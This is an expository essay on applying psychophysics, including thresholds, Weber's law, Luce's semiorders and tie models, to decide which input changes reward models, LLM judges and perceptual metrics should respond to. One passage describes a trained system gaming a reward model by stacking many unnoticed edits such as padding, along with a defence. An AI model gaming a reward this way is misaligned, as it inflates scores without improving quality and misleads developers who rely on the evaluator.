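# Using psychophysics to decide which invariances a learned evaluator should have

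## Learned evaluators and the measurement of what people notice

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or compares outputs, such as chatbot replies, generated pictures or compressed recordings, in place of a human judge. Developers use one when they need more judgments than people can supply. An evaluator responds to some changes in its input and not to others, and its developers have to decide which changes it should respond to. Psychophysics can help them decide. This branch of experimental psychology relates measurable changes in a stimulus, such as a lamp getting brighter, to what observers report. Its researchers have spent more than 150 years developing ways to establish which changes people notice and how large a change must be before they notice it.

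### Reward models, LLM judges and perceptual metrics

Developers train a reward model on human comparisons to give each response a numerical score, then use the scores to rank responses or train another model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how one team trained its reasoning models, includes a typical example. The team added a linear predictor on top of the last hidden layer of the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct so that the network produced a single score, then trained it on pairs of responses where people had preferred one over the other.

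An LLM judge needs no such training. It is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs, a practice that Zheng and colleagues studied systematically in 2023, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026). *RightDiff* (2026) used off-the-shelf GPT-4o to choose between two candidate responses. Other prompts set a fixed scale, such as a template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that specifies an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

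A perceptual metric is a function meant to predict how different two images or sounds seem to people. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known learned example, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS passes both images through a network already trained for a task such as naming the object in a photograph, then adds up the weighted differences between their activations at several layers. Comparing pixels directly works badly because blurring a picture changes how it looks a great deal but changes its pixel values only a little.

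Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to about 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 88%. To train the model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one a person preferred. They then adjust the model's parameters to maximize the probability the formula assigns to the recorded choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward.

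The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula also assumes that a preference depends on the separate quality of each item and not on any interaction between them. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that without this assumption, a model could not score one image in isolation. The formula does not specify which features of a response may change r. That depends on the training data, which can contain incidental patterns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

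### One response in three versions

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot about the last boat home, and it replies, "The last ferry leaves at 9:40, so you should reach the harbour by nine." We could make any one of three edits to this reply: delete the comma, change the tone by making the second half "so get yourself to the harbour by nine for once," or change 9:40 to 8:40.

Removing the comma and altering the hour each change a single character, but the altered hour gives the traveller a wrong departure time that no longer fits the advice to arrive by nine. The rude version rewrites half the sentence but keeps every fact. The amount of text an edit changes is therefore a poor guide to how much the score should change. Altering the hour is a relevant change, meaning that it should affect the evaluation, while removing the comma is a nuisance change, which should not, at least when the evaluator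 grades travel advice rather than punctuation. A change in tone could be either, depending on what the evaluator is for.

Evaluators do not sort these cases correctly by default, and a change in wording that leaves the meaning intact can alter their verdicts even when the judged item stays fixed. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested twenty-five LLM judges from six providers on 880 items, each under two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. To account for ordinary randomness, the researchers compared each judge's agreement across the two wordings with its agreement with itself on an identical prompt. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by more than the margin the researchers had set for a practically meaningful effect. Because the study reworded the judge's instructions rather than the response, it does not show how a judge would treat the missing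 comma.

An engineer who wants to do better first needs to know how people respond to the same edits. Asking them directly ("would you notice a missing comma?") is unreliable, and psychophysics developed to deal with roughly this problem.

### Thresholds and how experimenters find them

An absolute threshold is the weakest stimulus that an observer can detect at a set rate, such as the faintest tone or the fewest typing errors that make a page look faulty. A difference threshold, usually called the just-noticeable difference (JND), is the size of change to an existing stimulus that people detect at a set rate, often 75% correct when guessing gives 50%. The change might be one tone getting louder or one reply growing longer than another. Measuring either threshold takes many trials because the same person may detect a faint stimulus or small change on one trial and miss it on the next.

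The simplest procedure is the method of constant stimuli. The experimenter fixes several stimulus values, presents each many times in random order and records the answers. Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022), in *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*, flashed a black disk for a sixtieth of a second, then a reference disk 1.6 degrees of visual angle across, and asked observers whether the first was smaller or larger. Seven diameters appeared 24 times each and two extreme ones eight times each, for a total of 184 trials. Many of those trials gave little information because the answer was obvious.

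Adaptive procedures save trials by choosing each stimulus based on earlier answers. In a simple staircase, the experimenter shrinks or enlarges the stimulus by a fixed step after every response, until it hovers around the threshold. QUEST+, a Bayesian procedure, assumes a shape for the observer's response curve, updates its estimate of the curve's parameters after each answer, and picks the next stimulus expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In the disk experiment, the staircase took 76 trials on average and QUEST+ took 64.

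Choosing a procedure for these savings can also change the measured JND. Estimates of which disk looked equal to the reference agreed across all three procedures, but the average JND was 0.096 degrees with constant stimuli and 0.075 with QUEST+, a significant difference for the same observers in the same session. With tilted gratings, which Paire and colleagues showed away from the centre of gaze, the JND ranged from 2.75 degrees of tilt under QUEST+ to 4.10 under the staircase. A specification that takes a threshold from a paper should therefore also include the procedure used to measure it.

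The task given to the observer also matters. In a same–different task, the observer sees two stimuli and reports whether they match. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task, the observer picks one of two options, such as the passage that contains the errors, so guessing gives 50% correct. An observer in a same–different task can answer "same" whenever in doubt, so the experimenter has to include identical pairs to measure how often the observer wrongly answers "different". Forced choice is less open to this kind of bias, although an observer may still favour the left-hand option.

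Researchers also use the name 2AFC for tasks that have no correct answer. For the dataset behind LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues showed people a small image patch with two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. They gathered about 484,000 of these judgments, at about three seconds each. The judgments rank the distortions but don't give a detection threshold, because a person can see both distortions clearly and still have to choose. Zhang and colleagues also worried that participants could decide for themselves which kind of similarity to judge, such as color or shape when asked whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. They therefore added a same–different test, in which a reference and a distorted patch appeared for one second each with a quarter of a second between them. Answers in this test are right or wrong, and mistaking a distorted patch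 for the reference is evidence that a person didn't notice the distortion.

### The psychometric function

The curve that relates the size of a change to the probability that an observer detects it is the psychometric function. It is typically S-shaped: flat where the change is too small to see, steep in the middle, flat again where nobody could miss it. For a 2AFC task a convenient version is

p(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − τ))).

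Here x is the size of the change, p(x) is the proportion of correct answers, τ is the threshold and k is the steepness. The leading 1/2 is the guess rate. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives a fuller version that allows other guess rates and adds a lapse rate for the mistakes people make no matter how easy the trial is.

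In an invented example, readers see two copies of a reply, one clean and one with x typos, and must pick the faulty copy. The threshold τ is 4 typos and the slope k is 1. With 2 typos, the exponential term is exp(2), about 7.39, so the fraction is 1/8.39, or 0.12, and readers score 0.50 + 0.06, about 56%. With 4 typos, the fraction is one half and the score is 75%. With 6 typos, the score is about 94%. A steeper curve, with k = 2, would have the same threshold, but readers would score 51% with 2 typos and 99% with 6. Two groups can therefore have the same JND but differ considerably in how often they catch errors above and below it.

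If readers guess whenever they miss the typos, the fraction is the share of trials on which they actually noticed them, which is 12% at 2 typos, 50% at 4 and 88% at 6. Readers therefore sometimes notice changes below threshold. Over 10,000 trials with 2 typos, they would pick the faulty copy about 5,600 times, whereas guessing alone would give 5,000, give or take about 50.

The formula is the Bradley-Terry curve rescaled to run from 0.5 to 1, so a just-noticeable difference (JND) can be converted into units of reward. However, the formula gives the probability of judging a difference correctly, while the Bradley-Terry curve gives the probability of preferring one item to another.

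For the same data, the threshold depends on how the analyst defines it. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2026), in *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, drew two curves for judging whether a signal lasted longer than half a second, one a function of duration and the other of its logarithm. The curves look the same. If the just-noticeable difference (JND) is the distance from the 50% point to the 75% point, it is 76.9 milliseconds on one curve and 90.8 on the other. Defining it as half the distance between the 25% and 75% points, as many laboratories do, changes the 90.8 to 83.9 milliseconds.

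### Weber's law

People compare quantities more by ratio than by absolute difference. Weber's law, from the nineteenth-century anatomist Ernst Heinrich Weber, states that the just-noticeable difference (JND), ΔS, grows in proportion to the starting value, S, so ΔS = w × S, where w is a constant called the Weber fraction. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that lines of 1 and 2 centimetres are as easy to tell apart as lines of 2 and 4 centimetres.

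Suppose Weber's law held for the length of a text, with an invented fraction of 10%. Readers would notice that a 100-word reply had grown after 10 extra words, but a 1,000-word reply would need 100. Adding 60 words would be noticeable in a 300-word answer but go unnoticed in a 1,500-word one. An evaluator that ignored length differences of up to 50 words would therefore miss changes that readers notice in short replies and react to changes they don't notice in long ones.

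It would take an experiment to show whether length in words behaves like this, but the law does apply to more than simple sensations. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (Quadri and Rosen, 2021) describes several experiments in which it fitted people's ability to tell a stronger correlation from a weaker one in a chart.

Weber's law breaks down at extreme values. Studies reviewed in Penconek's *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (2025) found that it held for 1,000-hertz tones between 10 and 40 decibels. Listeners did worse than the law predicts below 10 decibels, and steadily better than it predicts from 40 to 90. The departures are large for dim light. The failure at the low end is easy to see with text, because nobody could add or remove a tenth of a one-word reply.

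### A threshold belongs to a task, an instruction and a population

The human threshold for noticing typos is likely to depend on how it is measured, as well as on the typos themselves. In *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much contrast 69 people needed to see gray circles on a checkerboard, using four procedures that all aimed at 70% correct. The average threshold was 44 units of screen intensity with a classic staircase and 33 with a staircase in which half the trials contained no circles. When retested at the lower value, participants were right 71% of the time. At the thresholds from the other three procedures they were right 84% or 85% of the time, so those thresholds were too high. The classic staircase takes account only of whether people report circles that are present, so most participants'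 reluctance to say yes raised their measured thresholds. Separating discriminability (how well an observer tells two cases apart) from criterion (how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a difference) avoids confusing this reluctance with poor eyesight.

Instructions also affect the result, because they tell people what to look for. A reader told to check the times in the ferry reply will catch an altered hour that a reader told to rate its friendliness will miss. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), which presents a newer perceptual metric, therefore names an aspect, such as lighting, object pose or background, before asking people which images are alike. Pay may matter as well. In Zhang's mathematical model of costly attention (*A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, 2025), the psychometric curve gets steeper when the rewards for being right go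 up, though this is a prediction and not a measurement.

JNDs also vary between people and with practice. Among the 21 observers, mostly young adults, whose disk judgments Paire and colleagues analysed, individual JNDs under constant stimuli ranged from 0.05 to 0.17 degrees, more than a factor of three. With the tilted gratings, JNDs shrank between the first and last blocks of trials, within an hour, so practised observers count as a different population from fresh ones. Evaluators mostly learn averages, which hide these differences. *CLPIPS* (2026) points out that standard image metrics approximate an "average" perception rather than any one person's. The same problem affects the preference data behind reward models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many raters' comparisons yields a score that reflects how the developers sampled and combined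 those raters and does not recover a neutral human preference.

### The human invariance profile

A requirement for an evaluator has to cover many kinds of change at once, and one threshold covers one. The human invariance profile is the set of human thresholds for many kinds of change, measured under stated conditions. Each entry gives the kind of change, its unit, the task and instruction, the population and the resulting threshold. A fragment of one, with every number invented, might look like this:

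| Change | Task and instruction | Readers | Threshold at 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in a 300-word reply | Pick the faulty copy, no time limit | General adult readers | 4 typos |
| Typos in a 300-word reply | Pick the faulty copy in 20 seconds | General adult readers | 7 typos |
| Typos in a 300-word reply | Pick the faulty copy, no time limit | Professional proofreaders | 1 typo |
| Added words | Pick the longer reply | General adult readers | 10% of length |

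The typos take up three rows because they have three thresholds, and an engineer must choose the row that fits the evaluator's purpose. "Invariance" also slightly overstates what people show. An invariant evaluator gives exactly the same output after a change, whereas human detection fades gradually as the change gets smaller.

For images, the same–different data of Zhang and colleagues cover 425 types of distortion, which is nearly broad enough for a profile. With only three answers for each of 9,600 pairs, the data are enough to rank pairs by how easily people confuse them, but not to fit a separate curve to every distortion. For text, only parts of a profile exist, partly because many textual changes have no obvious unit. Typos and words can be counted, but rudeness can't, so an experimenter who wants a threshold for tone must first construct a graded series of rewrites and show that readers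 agree on their order. Changed facts are even harder to measure. Minutes, for example, are a poor unit for an error in a ferry's departure time. If the ferry leaves at 9:40, a reply that gives 8:40 is wrong by an hour and one that gives 9:50 by only ten minutes, but a traveller who relies on 8:40 just has to wait, while one who relies on 9:50 may miss the boat.

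## Ignoring a change exactly and tolerating it within a margin

An engineer with a human invariance profile still has to turn it into a requirement for the evaluator. Requiring the same score for any two replies that readers cannot tell apart does not work, because small differences add up. Suppose again that readers notice a change in length only once it reaches 10%. If we lengthen a 300-word reply by 9% nine times in a row, it grows to about 650 words. Readers cannot tell any version from the one before it, so the evaluator would have to give all ten versions the same score, even though readers can easily tell the first from the last.

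In mathematical terms, indistinguishability is not transitive: A may look like B, and B like C, while A and C plainly differ. Equality of scores is transitive, and that mismatch causes the trouble. Suppose a score f satisfies f(x) = f(y) whenever readers cannot tell x from y, and take a chain of items x₀, x₁, ..., xₙ in which readers cannot tell any item from the next. Then

f(x₀) = f(x₁) = f(x₂) = ... = f(xₙ).

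The score is constant along the whole chain, so the evaluator is blind to the difference between the two ends, however large it is.

So any evaluator that scores the two ends differently must change its score at some step that people don't notice. Rounding the scores doesn't avoid this. If an LLM judge that uses whole numbers gives the short reply a 7 and the long one a 5, its score must drop by at least a full point between two versions that readers cannot tell apart.

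The measurements don't support exact equality, because readers sometimes notice changes below the threshold. A rule of exact invariance treats that small response as zero, and a long chain of such changes repeats this error at every step.

### Luce's semiorders

Economists ran into the same problem with preferences, because standard utility theory assumes that indifference is transitive. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, repeats a counterexample from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. In it, the sugar in 401 cups of coffee rises from one cube to five, a hundredth of a cube at a time. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube to coffee with five will be indifferent between each cup and the next, but will still prefer the first cup to the last.

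Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave axioms for preferences of this kind. They turn out to be substantially equivalent to a utility theory with a just-noticeable difference (JND) at every level of utility. Luce named the structure a semiorder, although *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) traces the model back to Wiener in 1915 and Armstrong in 1939. In its simplest form, each item has a utility u, and there is one fixed threshold δ:

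a person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Scott and Suppes proved in 1958 that a finite set of preferences fits this formula if and only if it meets three conditions, which Suzuki lists:

- Nobody prefers an item to itself.
- If w beats x and y beats z, then w beats z or y beats x. (Whichever of w and y has the higher utility must beat both losers.)
- If w beats x and x beats y, then any fourth item z either loses to w or beats y. (Two noticeable steps are too far apart for one item to be indistinguishable from both ends.)

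A fixed δ can accommodate Weber's law if we use a logarithmic scale. If readers notice a reply is longer only when its length grows by more than a factor of 1.1, the threshold in log length is ln 1.1, about 0.095, whatever the starting length. Where no change of scale makes the threshold constant, mathematicians use interval orders, in which each item has its own threshold. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) relaxes the model in another way, by allowing a range between the smallest difference people sometimes perceive and the smallest they perceive reliably, which is closer to a psychometric function.

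In a semiorder, comparisons with other replies can show which of two replies is better even when readers cannot tell the two apart. Suppose δ is 1 and three replies have utilities of 0, 0.3 and 1.1. A reader cannot choose between the first two, but prefers the third to the first and has no preference between the third and the second. The second must therefore be better than the first. This suggests that an evaluator would do better to keep u as its score and apply δ only when deciding whether a difference is large enough to act on.

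### Replacing equality with a margin

A tolerance requires |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ε whenever readers cannot tell x from y. Over a chain of n steps, each too small for readers to notice, the score can change by up to nε, so the evaluator can score the two ends differently.

A tolerance alone does not require an evaluator to respond to relevant changes, since one that gives every input the same score meets any tolerance. The specification therefore also needs a minimum, M, by which a relevant change must move the score. If n tolerated steps add up to a relevant change, and each may move the score by at most ε, then M cannot be larger than nε. For example, to separate the first and last of Luce's cups, which are 400 steps apart, by 2 points, an engineer would have to tolerate movements of at least 0.005 points per step.

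People can tolerate a change within a margin even when they perceive it. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, observe that with money it makes more sense to speak of tolerating a change than of not perceiving it. People buying a house may not focus on price differences as large as their monthly salary. These differences still add up, and a buyer who tolerates twelve of them loses a year's salary.

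A system optimized against a score can accumulate many small changes that each stay within the evaluator's margin. If a reward model has a margin of ε = 0.05, an edit that readers don't notice, such as a few words of padding, can raise the reward by the full 0.05. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one such edit gives the new version a 51% chance of being preferred, while a hundred raise the reward by 5 and the predicted chance to more than 99%. If the hundred edits each moved the reward up or down at random, the total change would typically be about 0.5 because most of the movements would cancel, but training selects edits that raise the reward.

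Shrinking ε slows the attack but doesn't stop it. A better safeguard is to have people compare the current output with a fixed reference, such as the system's output before training. If developers compare each version only with the one before it, every comparison can pass while quality drifts a long way.

### Changes to ignore exactly

Exact invariance is still right for some changes because we can tell from what they mean, without measuring a threshold, that they don't affect quality. The clearest case is the order in which a judge sees two answers. People can see which answer came first, and it may sway them, but being first doesn't make an answer better. The same goes for the arbitrary labels "A" and "B". The chain argument isn't a problem here, because swapping two answers twice restores the original order, so the chain contains only two arrangements of the same answers.

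A reward model that scores each response separately meets this requirement automatically, but an LLM judge that reads both responses in one prompt does not. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) model the judge's position bias as a constant b added to the true difference Δ between the items, so the first item wins with probability σ(Δ + b). If b = 0.5, the first of two equally good answers wins 62% of the time. The only acceptable value of b is zero. For equally good answers, developers can get the same result as b = 0 by asking the judge twice, once in each order, and averaging each answer's two win probabilities (62% and 38% average to 50%). Arnaudo and colleagues instead estimate b from the data so that it does not contaminate the items' scores.

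### Judges who may declare a tie

For changes that do come in degrees, an engineer needs a model of how often people will see no difference. The Bradley-Terry formula has no such outcome, since it splits all the probability between the two responses. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper added one. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, describes their assumption: the judge perceives the difference with some random error and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. Writing Δ for the reward gap and α for the threshold,

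P(win) = σ(Δ − α), P(loss) = σ(−Δ − α), P(tie) = 1 − P(win) − P(loss).

If the random error goes to zero, the judge prefers an item exactly when Δ exceeds α, which is Luce's rule. Setting α to zero instead gives the Bradley-Terry model.

If α = 1 and the rewards of ten responses rise in steps of 0.3, the higher of two neighbours has P(win) = σ(−0.7) = 0.33 and P(loss) = σ(−1.3) = 0.21, so neighbours tie 45% of the time. The lowest and highest responses differ by 2.7, so the highest has P(win) = σ(1.7) = 0.85 and P(loss) = σ(−3.7) = 0.02, and the two tie 13% of the time. The last column of the table gives the tie rate under a rival model by Davidson, set so that responses with equal rewards tie equally often in both models.

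| Steps apart | Reward gap | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins | Tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 33% | 45% | 21% | 46% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 40% | 43% | 17% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 48% | 39% | 13% | 44% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 62% | 30% | 8% | 40% |
| 9 | 2.7 | 85% | 13% | 2% | 29% |

Responses one or two steps apart most often tie, and from three steps on the better response most often wins. The most common verdicts therefore form a semiorder. The tie rate alone barely distinguishes neighbouring responses from equally good ones (45% against 46%). The difference between wins and losses is more informative, but it typically takes about 150 comparisons of one neighbouring pair for that difference to reach two standard errors from zero.

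Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different principle. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trace it to Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio of wins to losses to depend only on the strengths of the two items, exactly as in Bradley-Terry. Davidson then made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities. In terms of reward, the three outcomes are in the proportions

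win : loss : tie = exp(Δ/2) : exp(−Δ/2) : 2ν,

where ν sets how common ties are. For the ends of the chain, the ratio of wins to losses is exp(2.7), about 15 to 1. Under Rao and Kupper it is about 35 to 1. Ties also die away more slowly in Davidson's model: the two ends still tie 29% of the time. If ties come from a limit on perception, Rao and Kupper's account is the more natural one, and its faster decline is what we would expect when a difference becomes obvious. Davidson's has a practical attraction that Yan points out. When every pair meets equally often, it ranks items just as a league table would with two points for a win and one for a tie.

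Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, combines Luce's semiorders and his later theory of choice in a single model. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, learns the shape of the curve from the data instead of fixing it as σ. The learned curve can be flat at 50%, so two items with different ratings can come out as an exact tie. However, this happens when there is too little data to rank the items, which is not the same as people being unable to tell them apart. Yamasaki tested the model on football, baseball and tennis results.

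### What happens when developers train with ties

Developers often discard ties, which removes the comparisons that show what people fail to distinguish. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of the language model Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses before applying direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Instead, it treats the trained model as its own evaluator, where a response's reward is a constant times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model.

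Chen and colleagues built versions of DPO on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas and tested them on two translation tasks and one summarization task. For translation from Chinese, they had the model BLOOMZ-mt-7b produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with the automatic metric BLEURT. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO, which had to treat one member of each tied pair as the winner, performed worse when tied pairs were added to its training data. With tied pairs included, the two modified versions performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model.

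The rewards on unseen pairs are more directly relevant to evaluators. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, with the constant at 0.1, the reward gap on tied pairs averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2. Since a gap of 5 means more than 99% confidence, the model was assigning near-certain preferences, in one direction or the other, between translations of almost equal quality. The Rao-Kupper version reduced the average to 0.0 and the standard deviation to 1.3. It also recognized 72% of tied pairs, up from 33%, but only 75% of clear pairs, down from 87%.

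These ties came from an automatic metric, and readers may easily tell apart two translations with nearly equal BLEURT scores. Related work on text has the same gap. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that ignoring ties biases the measured strength of preferences, but lists the lack of real human-labelled ties as a limitation. *TODO* (2024) also extends DPO to three outcomes, arguing that the standard loss cannot handle tied data.

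Two successors from 2026 deal with domains other than text. *Reward Lightning* trains a reward model for generated video with a version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties. It reports that the plain version often gives tied videos sizeable differences in reward, while the version with ties clusters those differences near zero. Its tie parameter is 5. In Rao and Kupper's formula, where that parameter is exp(α), this value would make equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues used 3, which makes equals tie half the time. Both teams chose their values without measuring how often people see no difference. *RENEW*, which trains models to predict what happens in mazes and puzzles, compared dropping ties with labelling them as 50% preferences and found small, inconsistent effects. Its ties were pairs with identical errors, so the comparison provides little evidence about pairs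 whose errors differ slightly.

Training with ties can also bring back the problem of the chain. In both tie models, a tie is most probable when the two rewards are equal, so training on a tie label moves the two rewards closer together. Suppose developers poll many readers on each neighbouring pair in the chain of ten and record only the most common verdict. All nine labels will be ties, and the best-fitting rewards will be equal for all ten responses. Developers can avoid this by keeping the individual verdicts, which include 33% wins and 21% losses, and by including pairs from far apart in the chain.

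### A unit for reward gaps

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses differ in reward by Δ, the odds of preferring the higher-reward one are exp(Δ). A 75% preference means odds of 3 to 1, so it corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. This gap is a natural unit for margins because 75% is also the usual criterion for a just-noticeable difference (JND) in a two-choice task. The ten responses span about two and a half of these units, and neighbours are about a quarter of a unit apart, which gives a predicted preference of 57% for the higher-reward neighbour.

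The unit is valid only if the evaluator's score gaps match people's choices. The tied translations under ordinary DPO were typically about 12 units apart, which is absurd for ties. Before using ln 3 as a margin, a developer should collect pairs that the evaluator scores about 1.1 apart and check that people prefer the higher-scoring response about 75% of the time. Checking only whether the better response scores higher can't reveal that the gaps are the wrong size.

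Letting judges declare ties also changes the unit. With α = 1 in the Rao-Kupper model, the better response wins 75% of all comparisons at a gap of 2.1, but it wins 75% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie at a gap of 0.76. A specification therefore has to state whether judges could declare ties and how the analyst counted them.

Even a well-calibrated gap of ln 3 is a preference threshold, not a detection threshold. A reader may spot a switch from "harbour" to "harbor" every time but not care which spelling a reply uses, so detection is 100% and preference is 50%. If readers choose at random when they miss a change, they must notice it on at least half the trials for 75% of their choices to favour one version. So along a series of growing changes, the preference threshold lies at or above the detection threshold, sometimes far above it. An engineer who used ln 3 as a detection threshold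 would ignore changes that readers see clearly.

A preference rate also mixes one person's inconsistency with disagreement between people. If 75% of judgments favour reply A, every reader may choose A three times out of four, or three-quarters of readers may always choose A while the rest always choose B. Bradley-Terry assigns a gap of ln 3 in both cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that people make these judgments under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly calls the Bradley-Terry formula a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

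Asking the same readers twice separates the two cases. Wavering readers would repeat their own choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), and readers with fixed opinions would repeat it every time. Two different readers would agree 62.5% of the time in either case, so collecting one judgment each from more people does not tell the cases apart. The distinction matters most when readers split evenly. If half of them firmly want the blunt version of the ferry reply and half the polite one, the fitted reward gap is zero, just as it would be if nobody noticed the change.

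## Whether a change that people miss should be ignored

Thresholds and tie rates describe how people respond. To turn them into requirements for an evaluator, a developer needs an argument with three premises:

- People cannot tell x from x′ under stated conditions.
- What people cannot tell apart does not differ in value for them.
- The evaluator should track value for them.

If all three hold, the evaluator should ignore the change from x to x′, or at least tolerate it within a margin.

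Using human perception to decide what an evaluator should ignore works for a holiday photo on a web page. People will only look at the photo, so they lose nothing if a compressed copy looks the same as the original, and an image metric would be wrong to score the copy lower. This approach works less well where people can miss something they care about or respond to something that shouldn't count.

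### What it takes to show that people cannot tell

Engineers call a compressed image "visually lossless" when nobody can see the damage. A standard test from ISO/IEC (2015) measures whether an observer can distinguish the compressed image from the uncompressed original. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes how the test works with flicker. The observer sees the original and a second picture that switches rapidly between the original and the compressed copy, often at 8 hertz. The observer then has to pick the one that does not flicker.

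Flicker exposes differences that are hard to see in ordinary viewing. A newer JPEG method, described in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025), exposes even more by combining flicker with enlarging part of the picture and doubling every pixel difference between original and copy. A copy that passes such a test should look the same as the original almost anywhere, but one that fails may still look perfect on a phone. *JPEG AIC2026* (2026) notes that the older flicker test also gives no scale of perceived quality, so it cannot show how much worse a failed copy looks. *Perspectives on the definition of visually lossless quality* (2018) concluded from a range of experiments that a single definition of "visually lossless" may not be appropriate, and proposed several levels, each linked to the test used to establish it.

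Even a small addition to the task can move a threshold. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Localization of Just Noticeable Difference for Image Compression*, had online workers move a slider until they could just see flicker, then click on three places where they saw it. An earlier study had used the same 300 pictures and a similar slider, but no clicking. Most average thresholds were higher in the new study, probably because workers turned up the distortion until they could find three flickering places. On the line fitted to the JPEG pictures, an earlier threshold of 50 on a 100-step scale corresponds to a new one of about 62. The order of the pictures changed less, with a rank correlation between the two studies of 0.83 for JPEG and 0.74 for a second format, BPG. The ranking of pictures by how well they hide compression is therefore more reliable than the exact level at which people see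 it.

In theory, pay matters too. In simulations of Zhang's model of costly attention, raising the reward for a correct answer eightfold doubled the steepness of the fitted psychometric curve and cut the rate of lapses on easy trials from about 21% to 1%. Real money had a much smaller effect in the experiments described below.

Results also depend on who takes the test. In *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* (Leivada, Mitrofanova and Westergaard, 2021), 276 Greek speakers judged sentences such as "More people have been to London than I have", which sounds fine but has no coherent meaning. The half who had lived abroad for at least four years and also spoke a Germanic language rejected 56% of these sentences, while the other half rejected 39%. The two groups were about equally accurate on ordinary sentences, but the bilinguals were slower throughout,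 so some of their advantage may come from taking more time.

Differences in how people perceive the same image can be stable. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated ambiguous handwritten digits, such as a shape that some people read as a 3 and others as a 5. They asked 246 participants to read the digits, then tuned neural networks to each person's answers. Tuning improved the network's predictions of the person's other answers for 241 of the 246 participants, which would be unlikely if the disagreements were just noise.

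A defender of the argument can accept all this, because the premise is limited to stated conditions. A developer can measure thresholds with the devices, instructions and time limits that people will have, and claim nothing beyond that. This is a good reply, but it means that a requirement can go out of date. If a photo site adds a zoom button, for example, thresholds measured without it no longer apply.

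### The average person or the keenest observer

Even with the conditions fixed, the developer has to choose whose threshold to use. Lin, Hosu and colleagues (2020), in *SUR-FeatNet*, describe how image-compression researchers handle this. They treat the just-noticeable difference (JND) as a quantity that varies across the population and define the satisfied user ratio at distortion level x as

SUR(x) = P(JND > x).

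*Prediction of Satisfied User Ratio for Compressed Video* (2017) counts a viewer as satisfied if the compressed video looks the same as the original. The satisfied user ratio is the share of viewers who are satisfied at a given compression level. An engineer picks a share, such as 75%, and compresses the image or video as far as possible while keeping at least that share satisfied.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose that individual thresholds on a scale of 100 distortion levels follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10 (both numbers invented):

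| Whose threshold counts | Highest distortion allowed |
|---|---|
| The average viewer | 40 |
| 75% of viewers satisfied | 33 |
| 99% of viewers satisfied | 16 |
| The keenest of 30 viewers | about 20 |
| The keenest of 1,000 viewers | about 8 |

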